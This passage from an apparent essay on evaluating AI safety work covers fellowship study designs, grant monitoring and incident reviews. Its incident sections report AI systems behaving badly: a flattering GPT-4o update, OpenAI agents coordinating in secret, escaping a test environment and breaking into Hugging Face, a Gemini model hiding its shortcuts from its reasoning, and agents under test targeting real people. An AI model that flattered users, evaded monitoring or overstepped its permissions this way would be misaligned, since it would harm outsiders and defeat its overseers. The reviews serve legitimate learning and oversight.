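4. Search for both groups in the same public sources, such as career profiles and conference proceedings, and replace names with codes.
5. Remove the fellowship from each career history, then give the histories to someone who does not know who got in. That person decides who holds a safety job.
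6. Publish the totals, whatever they are.

The plan matters because analysts have many outcomes to choose from. If a programme has no effect and an analyst tests five unrelated outcomes, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Programme staff could also run the study privately and release it only if the result was good. If the plan is public, readers can see that a study was planned but its results were never released.

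Relying on consent can bring back the bias that surveys have, because rejected applicants who have left AI safety may be less willing to take part. Evaluators should report how many accepted and how many rejected applicants refused.

### Objections to the cut-off design

The estimate holds only near the cut-off, so it can't answer the objection that a programme exists mainly for its few best participants.

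Noisy scores are less of a problem than they seem. When a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale, his ratings changed by 0.05 points on average, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. Someone a few tenths of a point above the cutoff is therefore barely more promising than someone just below it, which is what the design requires. Noise is a problem when reviewers use the same scale for different things, because a 7 from one panel may then mean something different from a 7 from another. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores on applications that two reviewers read.

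Some programmes don't have a fixed number of places. ML4Good, for example, sometimes admits everyone who meets an absolute standard, so the cut-off depends on a judgement about who is good enough. The design still works if people just above and below the cut-off are otherwise similar, but it fails if staff raise favoured applicants' scores to get them in. Warning signs would include an unusual cluster of scores just above the cut-off, or a jump at that point in how much applicants had published before applying.

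At MATS, mentors choose the fellows, so a high score improves an applicant's chances without guaranteeing a place. The evaluator can allow for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of admission. If scoring above the cutoff raises that chance from 20% to 80% and raises the job rate by 6 percentage points, the estimated effect of admission is 6/0.6, or 10 percentage points. This correction assumes that scoring above the cutoff helps people only by getting them admitted. It also magnifies the uncertainty, so it needs an even larger sample.

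### Drawing lots for the last places

A lottery removes the need to fit lines, because the groups differ only by chance. It need only cover some applicants. The fellowship's staff could admit their 40 favourite applicants as usual, then draw lots among the next 40 for the last 20 places. The people in those 20 places would rank about 60th on average instead of about 50th, which matters little if staff can hardly tell those applicants apart.

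One draw produces only 20 winners and 20 losers, so a 15-point gap between them would have a confidence interval from −14 to +44. Ten such draws would narrow the interval to between +6 and +24. A fellowship with two cohorts a year would take five years to hold ten draws, while five such fellowships working together could hold them in one year.

To run a lottery without forcing applicants on mentors, staff could ask a mentor to name two people they would be equally happy to supervise, then toss a coin to choose between them. Mentors with one outstanding candidate would stay out of the draw, so the result would not cover those candidates.

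Applicants may still resent losing a place by chance. To reduce this resentment, a programme could explain the draw in advance and give those who lose a certificate saying that they met the standard. The certificate would also change what the study measures. Part of a fellowship's value is its name on a CV, and the certificate would give some of that value to the applicants who lost. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would then be closer to the effect of the training itself, which a funder may care about more.

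Grant-makers can use the same design when they have more good proposals than they can fund. The British Academy, for example, has awarded some small research grants by lottery among eligible proposals.

### Tracing a law back to its causes

Evaluators of policy work can't randomise which parliament gets an AI bill, so they have to investigate individual cases. In a hypothetical case, a parliament passes a law requiring frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a think tank that received £600,000 takes credit for the deadline.

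Contribution analysis structures the investigation in six steps. John Mayne, a specialist in public-sector performance, described them in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a brief for agricultural research organisations. The evaluator starts by choosing a question that can be answered. "Did the think tank make a difference to the deadline?" is more manageable than "How much of the law did the think tank cause?", which probably has no answer because dozens of people shaped the law. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) warns that the method doesn't suit questions about return on investment. The evaluator should also check that the claim is plausible for a group of that size, and stop if it isn't.

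The second step is to write out the theory of change with its assumptions and risks. Here, the think tank publishes a paper and briefs a committee's staff, who put the deadline in a draft. The deadline survives amendment, developers report incidents sooner, and officials prevent further harm. The evaluator also lists other possible causes of the deadline's adoption. A widely reported incident may have alarmed legislators, or the drafters may have copied European law's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches.

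Next, the evaluator gathers existing evidence on each link and each rival cause, writes a provisional account, and notes its weak points. The fifth step is to seek new evidence on those points, perhaps by interviewing the drafters and the bill's opponents. The evaluator then revises the account and repeats the process if necessary.

ILAC distinguishes what a programme controls, what it influences directly and what it influences only indirectly. The think tank controls its paper and can directly influence committee staff, but it never meets most of the engineers who will report incidents. In a vaccination programme, evaluators can sometimes stop once they confirm that people received the vaccine, because earlier research showed that it works. Nobody has comparable evidence that incident reporting makes AI safer, so evaluators who stop at the deadline should not claim any reduction in risk.

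Process tracing helps the evaluator weigh each piece of evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests, which differ in how much a claim gains by passing and loses by failing:

| Test | Evidence to look for in the invented case | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The think tank briefed the bill's sponsor before the first draft | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker |
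| Hoop | The think tank proposed 72 hours before any draft included it | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A drafter's email pastes the think tank's wording into the bill | Strong confirmation | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file identifies the think tank as the only source | The claim stands and its rivals fall | The claim fails |

According to BetterEvaluation, evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. They combine several weaker pieces instead, and probabilities can make the reasoning explicit. Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% chance that the deadline came from the think tank. The chance that an early proposal exists is 99% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, so finding one raises the estimate to 46%. The evaluator then looks for the drafter's email, which has a 40% chance of turning up if the claim is true and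 a 2% chance if it is false. Finding it raises the estimate to 94%. Failing to find it lowers the estimate only to 34%, because the email would probably not turn up even if the claim were true.

The probabilities are judgements, so evaluators should write them down before searching for evidence. Otherwise they may be tempted to treat whatever they find as decisive. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* combines the two methods in this way, and presents the result as greater confidence that an intervention had an impact, without measuring the size of that impact.

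Even 94% confidence about where the deadline came from doesn't tell the evaluator what would have happened without the think tank. The drafters might have copied the European rule a week later. Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations can also be true together. For example, the incident in the news may have made legislators want a deadline, and the think tank may have supplied the number.

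Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) used these methods in *Clearing the fog* to test claims about policy influence in Uganda, and BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes their use on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. AI governance groups could start with something simpler, such as phoning legislative staff to ask whose advice they used. Evaluations also need to check whether the advice was followed. One organisation reported that someone it had placed in the US government wrote the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

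### Indicators agreed before payment

Jack Lewars, the adviser who questioned a grantee about its 20 policy recommendations, suggests a cheaper method for policy grants. Before the donor pays, the two sides agree in writing on a few indicators, and the grantee gives each one a probability of success. They score the indicators once a year and keep the failures in the results. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote similar forecasts about their own grants, but in Lewars's method the grantee commits to the forecasts.

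In 2025 Lewars's firm worked out such a plan with a climate advocacy group. The group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a loan subsidy at the US energy department, a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 65% chance of getting a bipartisan permitting bill through that Congress. A promise to hold 50 meetings with lawmakers would have been easier to keep but much less informative.

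The probabilities discourage two kinds of exaggeration. A fundraiser who lists impressive goals has to admit that most are unlikely, and a grantee that is 95% sure of every goal invites questions about its ambition. Lewars wants donors to reward accurate probabilities more than a high success rate. He sees a refusal to name any clear indicators as a serious warning sign.

A single grantee's scores are weak evidence of how accurate its predictions are. A calibrated group that gave each of five independent indicators a 60% chance of success would achieve one or none of them about 9% of the time. A donor with 40 such grantees would have 200 predictions and should expect about 120 successes, within a range of roughly 106 to 134. If only 90 came true, the grantees were overconfident as a group, or they had all suffered the same setback, such as a change of government.

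Lewars calls this "monitoring" and doesn't claim that it measures impact. Donors could get a little closer to measuring impact by also asking grantees how likely success would be without their work. A group that estimated 60% with its work and 50% without it would be claiming to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Nobody could check the second estimate against an outcome, but a later process-tracing study could test the group's specific claim.

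### A nuclear funder that acted on a review

Reviewing a whole portfolio means asking whether the strategy behind many grants is working. The closest precedent for AI safety comes from work on nuclear risk. In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grant-maker, began a programme to reduce that risk by ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating stockpiles. It aimed for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. By June 2020 it had awarded $100.8 million through 228 grants.

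The foundation had hired an evaluation firm, ORS Impact, in 2017. The firm asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the two goals, whether the theory of change was adequate, and whether the political situation still offered openings. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) found good evidence for the early links in the theory. Grantees had produced credible proposals, kept diplomatic channels open, and contributed to decisions in individual countries, such as the closure of a plutonium reprocessing facility in South Carolina.

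The later links were much weaker. The treaty system was in considerably worse condition than in 2015, mostly for reasons beyond any grantee's control. ORS Impact could not see how the early gains would lead to a global agreement, and it concluded that there was no clear path to a stable system by 2025 unless both the political situation and the strategy changed.

At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to make a final set of grants worth about $30 million and then stop funding nuclear work (MacArthur Foundation, *a year of critical work and tough calls*). The programme's head told Inside Philanthropy that the decision rested on data from several sources, including grantees and experts (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). The foundation published an unfavourable evaluation of the programme and later had the same firm evaluate the final grants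 (MacArthur Foundation, *nuclear challenges capstone evaluation and learning synthesis*).

The foundation wrote down its goals first, with dates, and the evaluator measured outcomes, looked for other causes, and reported before a large decision. Few AI safety reviews have done this. But the evaluation may have had less influence than the timing suggests, because a new president had recently arrived and was reviewing all of the foundation's grant-making. He later said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation must end programmes to change with the times.

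The decision also went further than the evidence. ORS Impact had assessed one strategy, and the MacArthur Foundation warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be a misuse of them, yet the foundation then left the field altogether. The evaluation examined whether the foundation would reach its goals on time, not whether its grants made the world safer than it would otherwise have been. Grantees can do valuable work by slowing a decline and still fail such a test. An AI safety funder that aimed for a global treaty by 2030 could face the same problem, and might withdraw just as the danger was growing. It should ask the evaluator to compare continuing, changing the strategy and leaving.

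An evaluation's usefulness depends on its timing too. The Hewlett Foundation also commissioned an outside evaluation of its nuclear security work. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) appeared the year after the last grants, too late to improve any of them, though other funders could learn from it.

### A separate unit for evaluation

An institution that runs many projects can set up a permanent evaluation unit outside the departments that run them. One of the best-known is the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) at the World Bank, which lends to governments for development. Since 1976 the Bank has required staff to assess their own projects on completion. IEG checks their evidence and ratings, and at the time of its 2016 review of this self-evaluation system, it also examined about 15% of projects in more depth. IEG says its mandate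 includes telling the Bank's boards whether the system is adequate.

The World Bank's 2016 review, *Behind the Mirror*, drew on interviews with 110 managers and staff. It found that staff nearly always wrote the required reports, and that many experts considered the system as good as any comparable one. But staff approached the reports with a "compliance mindset" and seldom used what was in them. Many of the recorded lessons were too general to act on. IEG's *Learning from Evaluation* separately called the resulting organisational learning disappointing.

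Incentives were the main cause. Teams rated their own projects, IEG often lowered the ratings, and managers tracked the gap between the two. This gave staff a reason to worry more about defending a rating than explaining a failure. IEG also judged projects against objectives set years earlier, so a team that sensibly changed course could get a lower rating unless it had formally revised those objectives. Managers also paid more attention to the volume of lending than to results.

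The World Bank's management replied that IEG's checks were part of the problem, because they affected how candid staff were. IEG accepted in its review that it shared the responsibility. It had helped to design the system it was reviewing, so it was not a fully independent judge, though it had little to gain from such an unflattering conclusion.

Staff valued voluntary impact evaluations much more. Teams commissioned these when they had a question, and collected data to answer it. The review recommended more of them, along with changes to the rating system that would make it easier to experiment and adjust.

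The completion reports cost about $40,000 to $50,000 each. The whole self-evaluation system cost at least $15 million a year, or 0.6% of the administrative budget, excluding IEG's own costs. An AI safety version could be much smaller and serve several funders. If AI safety grants reach the $1 billion that a former grant-maker expected for 2026, contributing 0.2% of them would provide $2 million a year.

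Such a unit should pick some grants at random, so that funders can't steer it towards their successes, and others because someone has a decision to make about them. The Bank's private-sector arm already wrote its reports on investments that IEG picked at random. The unit should report to the funders' boards and have its budget fixed for several years. It should not score individual grant-makers, because they would soon learn to write grants that were easy to rate well.

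### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding makes evaluation a condition of payment. A funder promises to pay for good results after they appear, and investors can cover the costs until then in return for a share of the payment. The funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, and people who do useful work have a reason to document it.

Few funders in AI safety and related fields have tried paying for work after it is done. In 2015 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, tried buying credit for good work already done. In 2023 Scott Alexander and the team behind Manifund ran a trial with $20,000 for forecasting projects. Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has held much larger rounds, in which members vote on which past work deserves payment. These schemes have shown that a funder can pay in this way, but not that the promise of payment leads to better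 work than ordinary grants do.

The buyer still has to estimate what would have happened without the project, and votes or popularity are poor substitutes for that estimate. Retroactive payment can also reward reckless gambles. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing £1 million of good or £2 million of harm. On average it does £500,000 of net harm, but if the funder pays £1 million for success and charges nothing for failure, an investor would receive £500,000 on average. To avoid this, the funder would have to refuse payment for projects that looked harmful at the outset, even when they turned out well.

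## After-action reviews and incident reviews

An after-action review is a short, structured discussion held soon after an event. Participants discuss what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. A few colleagues can often work out in an hour whether an intervention went to plan, while estimating what it caused can take months and hundreds of people. The method suits anything with a clear beginning and end, such as a round of model testing, a product release or an emergency.

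### The Army's method

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. Until then, an exercise usually ended with a senior umpire telling the troops what they had done wrong. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the new method partly to those critiques and partly to the group interviews that the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers after combat in the Second World War. Laser equipment that registered hits also helped, because soldiers no longer had to rely on an umpire to judge who had shot whom.

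The Army's handbook, *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (1993), builds the discussion around four questions:

1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What happened?
3. Why did it happen that way?
4. What should the unit keep doing, and what should it do differently next time?

The unit meets during the exercise or straight after it, while people still remember the details. Everyone who took part attends if possible, including the soldiers who played the enemy, since they saw things the unit could not. A facilitator asks open questions and brings in records of the exercise. Rank does not decide who is right, so a private who heard the radio fail can correct a colonel who assumed it was working. Nobody gets a grade, because people who expect one start defending themselves.

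In *Learning in Action* (2000), the management scholar David Garvin described the Army's rule for dividing up the time in an after-action review. The first two questions get about a quarter of it, the third another quarter, and the fourth, deciding what to change, gets half.

Companies that copied the after-action review often dropped the follow-up after the meeting. Darling, Parry and Moore (2005), in *Learning in the Thick of It*, studied the regiment that plays the enemy at the Army's main training centre in California. Its leaders didn't treat a lesson as learned until soldiers had used it in a later battle and found that it worked. An office has no upcoming battle in which to test a lesson, so each change needs a named person to make it, a deadline, and a date when somebody else checks whether it happened and whether it helped.

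### How much debriefs improve performance

After-action reviews have better evidence behind them than most management techniques. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, with 2,136 participants. People and teams who held debriefs outperformed those who did not by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

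The paper describes this as an improvement of roughly 25%, meaning a rise of 25 percentile points rather than 25% more work done. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to the 75th. The gain was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real settings. It was larger when the debrief matched what the researchers measured, such as when a whole team discussed its work and the researchers then scored the team.

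Keiser and Arthur (2021) reached a similar result with more data. They analyzed 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average gain of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success. That would move an average performer to about the 79th percentile. The two meta-analyses overlap, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

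These results apply best to repeated tasks that are scored quickly, such as flying a simulator or treating a simulated patient. Model testing is fairly similar, since an institute may test many models a year in much the same way. Choosing grants is less similar, because a grant-maker may wait two years to see a result and then never face a similar choice. The studies also measured only whether people got better at a task and did not assess whether the task was worth doing.

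### Software failures and epidemics

Software engineers write up a similar discussion, called a post-mortem, after a service fails. John Allspaw's *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) describes how Etsy, an online marketplace, ran them. An engineer who caused a failure could give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that would help others prevent a repeat. In a blameless post-mortem, engineers still examine people's decisions, but they try to understand why each decision seemed sensible at the time to the person who made it.

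Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends that teams agree beforehand which events require a post-mortem, such as any data loss or any failure that monitoring missed, so that reviews are harder to skip. Its sample post-mortem gives each follow-up task an owner and a tracking number. It also has a section on where the team got lucky, which is useful because a failure that did little harm by chance may have the same cause as the next serious one.

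Some work has no natural end, and waiting for one can make a review useless. The World Health Organization recommends an after-action review within about three months of the end of a health emergency, but in mid-2020 nobody knew when the COVID-19 pandemic would end. That July, the organization published guidance for "intra-action reviews", in which a country's officials pause during a response to discuss what has and hasn't worked, then make changes. In 2023 it added an early action review, which compares the first days of an outbreak with set targets: seven days to detect it, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the initial response.

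A developer that releases a new model every few months is in much the same position as those officials. It could hold a review at each release without waiting for its safety policy to end, and set similar targets, such as a maximum number of days between an AI agent's first unauthorised action and someone noticing it.

### The lessons NASA collected

Recording lessons is much easier than getting people to use them. Since the 1990s, NASA has kept a database of lessons from its missions, the Lessons Learned Information System. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed NASA's programme and project managers. Its report, *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002), found that the managers did not routinely collect or share lessons and were unfamiliar with those from other parts of NASA.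 Managers said they lacked time and the agency seemed intolerant of mistakes.

Ten years later, NASA's inspector general examined the same database in *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Under agency rules, managers were supposed to consult the database and add to it, but they rarely did either, and most NASA centres had contributed very little for several years. The inspector general questioned whether the database was worth the roughly $750,000 a year NASA spent on it.

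The second audit checked whether the problem found by the first had been fixed, and it mostly had not. Busy managers have to search a database for a lesson that may not exist, whereas a changed checklist or a new default setting reaches them even if they don't look for it. The World Bank's completion reports had much the same problem.

### OpenAI's flattering update

AI companies have published several incident reviews since 2025. The useful ones are those where the reviewers examined causes inside the organisation, someone became responsible for each change, and someone later checked the changes.

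On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Engineers adjusted the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the day after. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer account published on 2 May, which he compared to a good post-mortem of an outage.

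OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The more valuable part concerns the decision to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

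This account is honest about an organisational cause, which was that managers overruled a warning. The list of remedies is weaker. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to add an optional early trial "in some cases", but it named nobody responsible and set no date for checking any of this. A company has good reasons to keep employees' names out of a public post, and OpenAI may have assigned the work internally, but it could have published deadlines.

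One promise, to add sycophancy tests to the release process, is easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports such a test, in which the main new model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early measurements of real use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These figures don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the other half of the failure, which was that managers didn't listen to uneasy testers.

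### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to the test. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents had been working together on an unapproved message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

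OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, along with a much longer technical report. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged two earlier signs of trouble: agents had used an internal software tool to communicate in May and had caused an outage in early July. Jackson and Ford add that an internal team had noticed the agents' message board in late May, so OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack.

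According to the report, the monitoring that OpenAI uses on its public products would also have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. The plan of action includes tighter network controls, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. This last measure suggests that the early warnings had not reached people who could connect them.

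Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had examined its machines more closely than itself. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that the report contains no reasoning from any employee. The next day, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he approved of some of the planned fixes but found little reflection on decisions or safety culture. This is a serious gap by the standard of a blameless post-mortem, because if a team saw the message board in May and carried on, a reviewer needs to know what the team thought it was seeing.

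Outsiders also investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examines what the agents did and why. It largely leaves the examination of OpenAI's management to OpenAI. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own models and warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. A model might overlook misconduct by a similar model, or misread it. Investigators could estimate the error by reading a random sample of the records themselves and counting what the AI had missed.

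OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as it learns more. It now attributes the break-in to models that resorted to unacceptable methods when a task was hard. This new diagnosis leads to changes in training as well as stronger isolation of the test environment. OpenAI would have missed the training changes if it had closed its review in July.

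In September, OpenAI began to publish such cases under a regular system. Its framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Four more cases brought the total to 19 by mid-October. OpenAI rated two of those four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

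Publishing 19 cases is far more open than publishing none, but readers can't tell from the count whether the problem is getting worse, because the count depends on how hard OpenAI looks and how many agents it runs. If OpenAI doubled its monitoring and the count rose from 19 to 30, agents might be behaving better than before. A rate, such as cases per million agent runs with the same monitoring, would be more informative. So would the delay between each event and its discovery, which OpenAI could report for every case and should be able to shorten.

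### Google's misplaced penalty

Google described a smaller mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which could easily have been mistaken for success. But it had partly learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, and the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

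The strongest part of this review is its measurement. Google's researchers checked what the model did as well as what it wrote, and so found that an apparent improvement was partly false. They used the result to explain why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The review is weaker on the organisation itself. Google does not seem to have publicly explained how the penalty was applied to the wrong text, who now checks for that error, or how long it lasted. A rule against penalising reasoning wouldn't prevent a repeat, because Google broke it by accident.

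### The UK institute reviews itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that summer, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cyber security challenge, and had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the task that targeted real people or organisations. A security alert on 28 July led staff to the activity, and they stopped it within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases this had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

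The institute examined its own role in the incident closely. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. Some of the tasks contained errors that made them seem impossible to solve properly. General security monitoring raised the alert, because nobody had built a system to monitor the test as it ran. The testers had also not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

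Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was blunter about this and the summer's other incidents. He told MPs in a statement on 7 September that existing good security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. AISI had described its settings as common practice in frontier model testing. Both statements can be true, but only if the whole field was testing its most capable models below the standard that cyber security specialists already recommended. AISI used tighter network controls in all its other tests. Like OpenAI, it had a suitable safeguard and had not applied it where the incident happened. Anyone reviewing these events together should therefore ask how testers decide which protections to leave off, and who has to agree.

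AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, add real-time monitoring, and re-examine how it designs tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had made these changes. Such a pause gives staff who want to resume work a strong reason to finish the changes. On 1 October, about eight weeks after the first report, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) addressed each promise in turn, reported that the institute had made the changes, and announced that it was resuming most of its testing.

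That is the most complete cycle among these reviews, though the institute reviewed its own work. In August it had announced that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that it was searching past tests for similar behaviour. The October update shows that the changes exist, but not whether they work. The institute already has figures it could use to start checking. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, was responsible for the unsanctioned behaviour in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). If that rate hadn't changed, 13 runs in a row without such behaviour would happen less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the runs are independent, which they weren't quite, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. The testers could also stage harmless rule-breaking during a test and count how often the new monitoring catches it.

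| Event | Causes inside the organisation | Changes | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update (OpenAI, 2025) | Examined: managers overruled testers, and no test existed | Listed, without public owners or deadlines | OpenAI measured flattery again; nothing public on how it makes release decisions |
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, 2026) | Partly: missed warnings and absent safeguards, little on people's reasoning | Published plan of action | Outsiders studied the agents, not the success of the fixes |
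| Misplaced penalty (Google, 2026) | Apparently not in public | A rule that Google already followed | None apparent |
| Agents acting outside a test (AISI, 2026) | Examined: an outdated judgement of risk | Three, tied to resuming tests | AISI reported all three as made; planned a METR review |

### Why incidents get reviewed

All four events led to a published account, most within weeks, while most of the training programmes and grants described earlier have gone years without a thorough evaluation. Incidents are hard to ignore because they happen on a particular date and usually have a victim, who may go public first. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, prompted the House of Commons science committee's letter to the AI minister. California and the European Union also require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, but no law requires a funder to report that a fellowship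 added nobody to the field, and nothing alerts the funder when this happens.

Incidents are also easier to study. The evidence is in computer logs from a few days, and everyone agrees that something went wrong. A team reviewing a fellowship has to trace careers over years and argue about what would have happened without it. Engineers already hold post-mortems as part of their job, but few grant-makers have a similar routine.

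An organisation can review near misses before any serious harm occurs. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems without success. METR (2026) believed that neither group had reached anything sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses, spent more on security, and published an account of them. Near misses are more common than disasters and give a team more to learn from, and people can discuss them more calmly.

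### What these reviews cannot show

An after-action review compares what a team did with what it intended to do, so a team that carries out a poor plan perfectly can get an excellent review. For example, an institute might finish every test on time and deliver a clear report to a developer whose staff had already found and fixed each flaw. The review would record a success even though the institute had changed nothing. To learn whether its reports had any effect, the institute would need a comparison, such as the randomised two-week delay described earlier.

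The same limit applies to harm. In its account of the update that made its model flatter users, OpenAI explained how the bad update got through, but not how many users it hurt or how much harm the company prevented by withdrawing it after three days.

Reviewing only failures also makes every ignored warning look obvious. Suppose OpenAI's testers had voiced similar doubts about 8 of the previous 20 updates, and 2 of those 8 turned out badly (these figures are invented). Blocking every release that testers doubted would have stopped both bad updates and delayed 6 good ones. That might be worthwhile, but nobody can judge it from the one case that went wrong. OpenAI could check its earlier releases to count how often testers raised such doubts and how often those updates turned out badly.

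### A one-page review

In this invented example, a government institute had ten working days, from 9 to 20 November 2026, to test a developer's new model before its release on 23 November. The next day, eight people met for an hour to review the testing: the five testers, their team lead, the institute's contact at the developer, and a facilitator from another team. They had the test plan, the access records and a log of every message to the developer, and the team lead spoke last.

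| Question | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| What was meant to happen? | Run 12 tests. Send the developer a report by Wednesday 18 November, leaving two full working days to fix serious flaws before release. |
| What happened? | Access began working on 11 November, two days late. We ran 9 tests and found serious flaws on 12, 13 and 18 November. We reported all three on the evening of 20 November. The developer fixed one before release. Two are still open. |
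| Why? | Each of us thought someone else had asked for the accounts, and the request went out on the first morning. We held the flaws back because a rule requires two senior signatures on findings that leave the institute. Managers wrote it for public reports. A junior tester wanted to send the first flaw at once, but the team lead thought the rule forbade it. |
| What should we keep or change? | Keep testing in pairs, which caught two false alarms. Make the two changes below. |

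The three flaws waited six, five and two working days, an average of 4.3. The first two were ready before the team missed its own deadline, so faster testing would not have helped much. The team decided against asking for two more testers for the same reason.

| Change | Who makes it | In place by | What the checker should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a trial run on every account three working days before testing starts, and postpone the start if it fails | Testing operations manager | 11 December 2026 | No testing days lost to missing access |
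| Let the team lead alone approve warnings to a developer, and send each serious flaw within one working day | Head of testing | 18 December 2026 | At least nine in ten serious flaws sent on time |

The facilitator also wrote down what would count as failure. If the operations manager skips the trial run even once, or if the average wait stays above one working day, the team has to meet again and work out why instead of marking the change as done. A researcher from outside the testing team will check the records on 30 April 2027. Because the institute may find only a few serious flaws over the winter, she can add a practice run in which a tester reports an invented flaw and the team lead has to get a warning ready to send.
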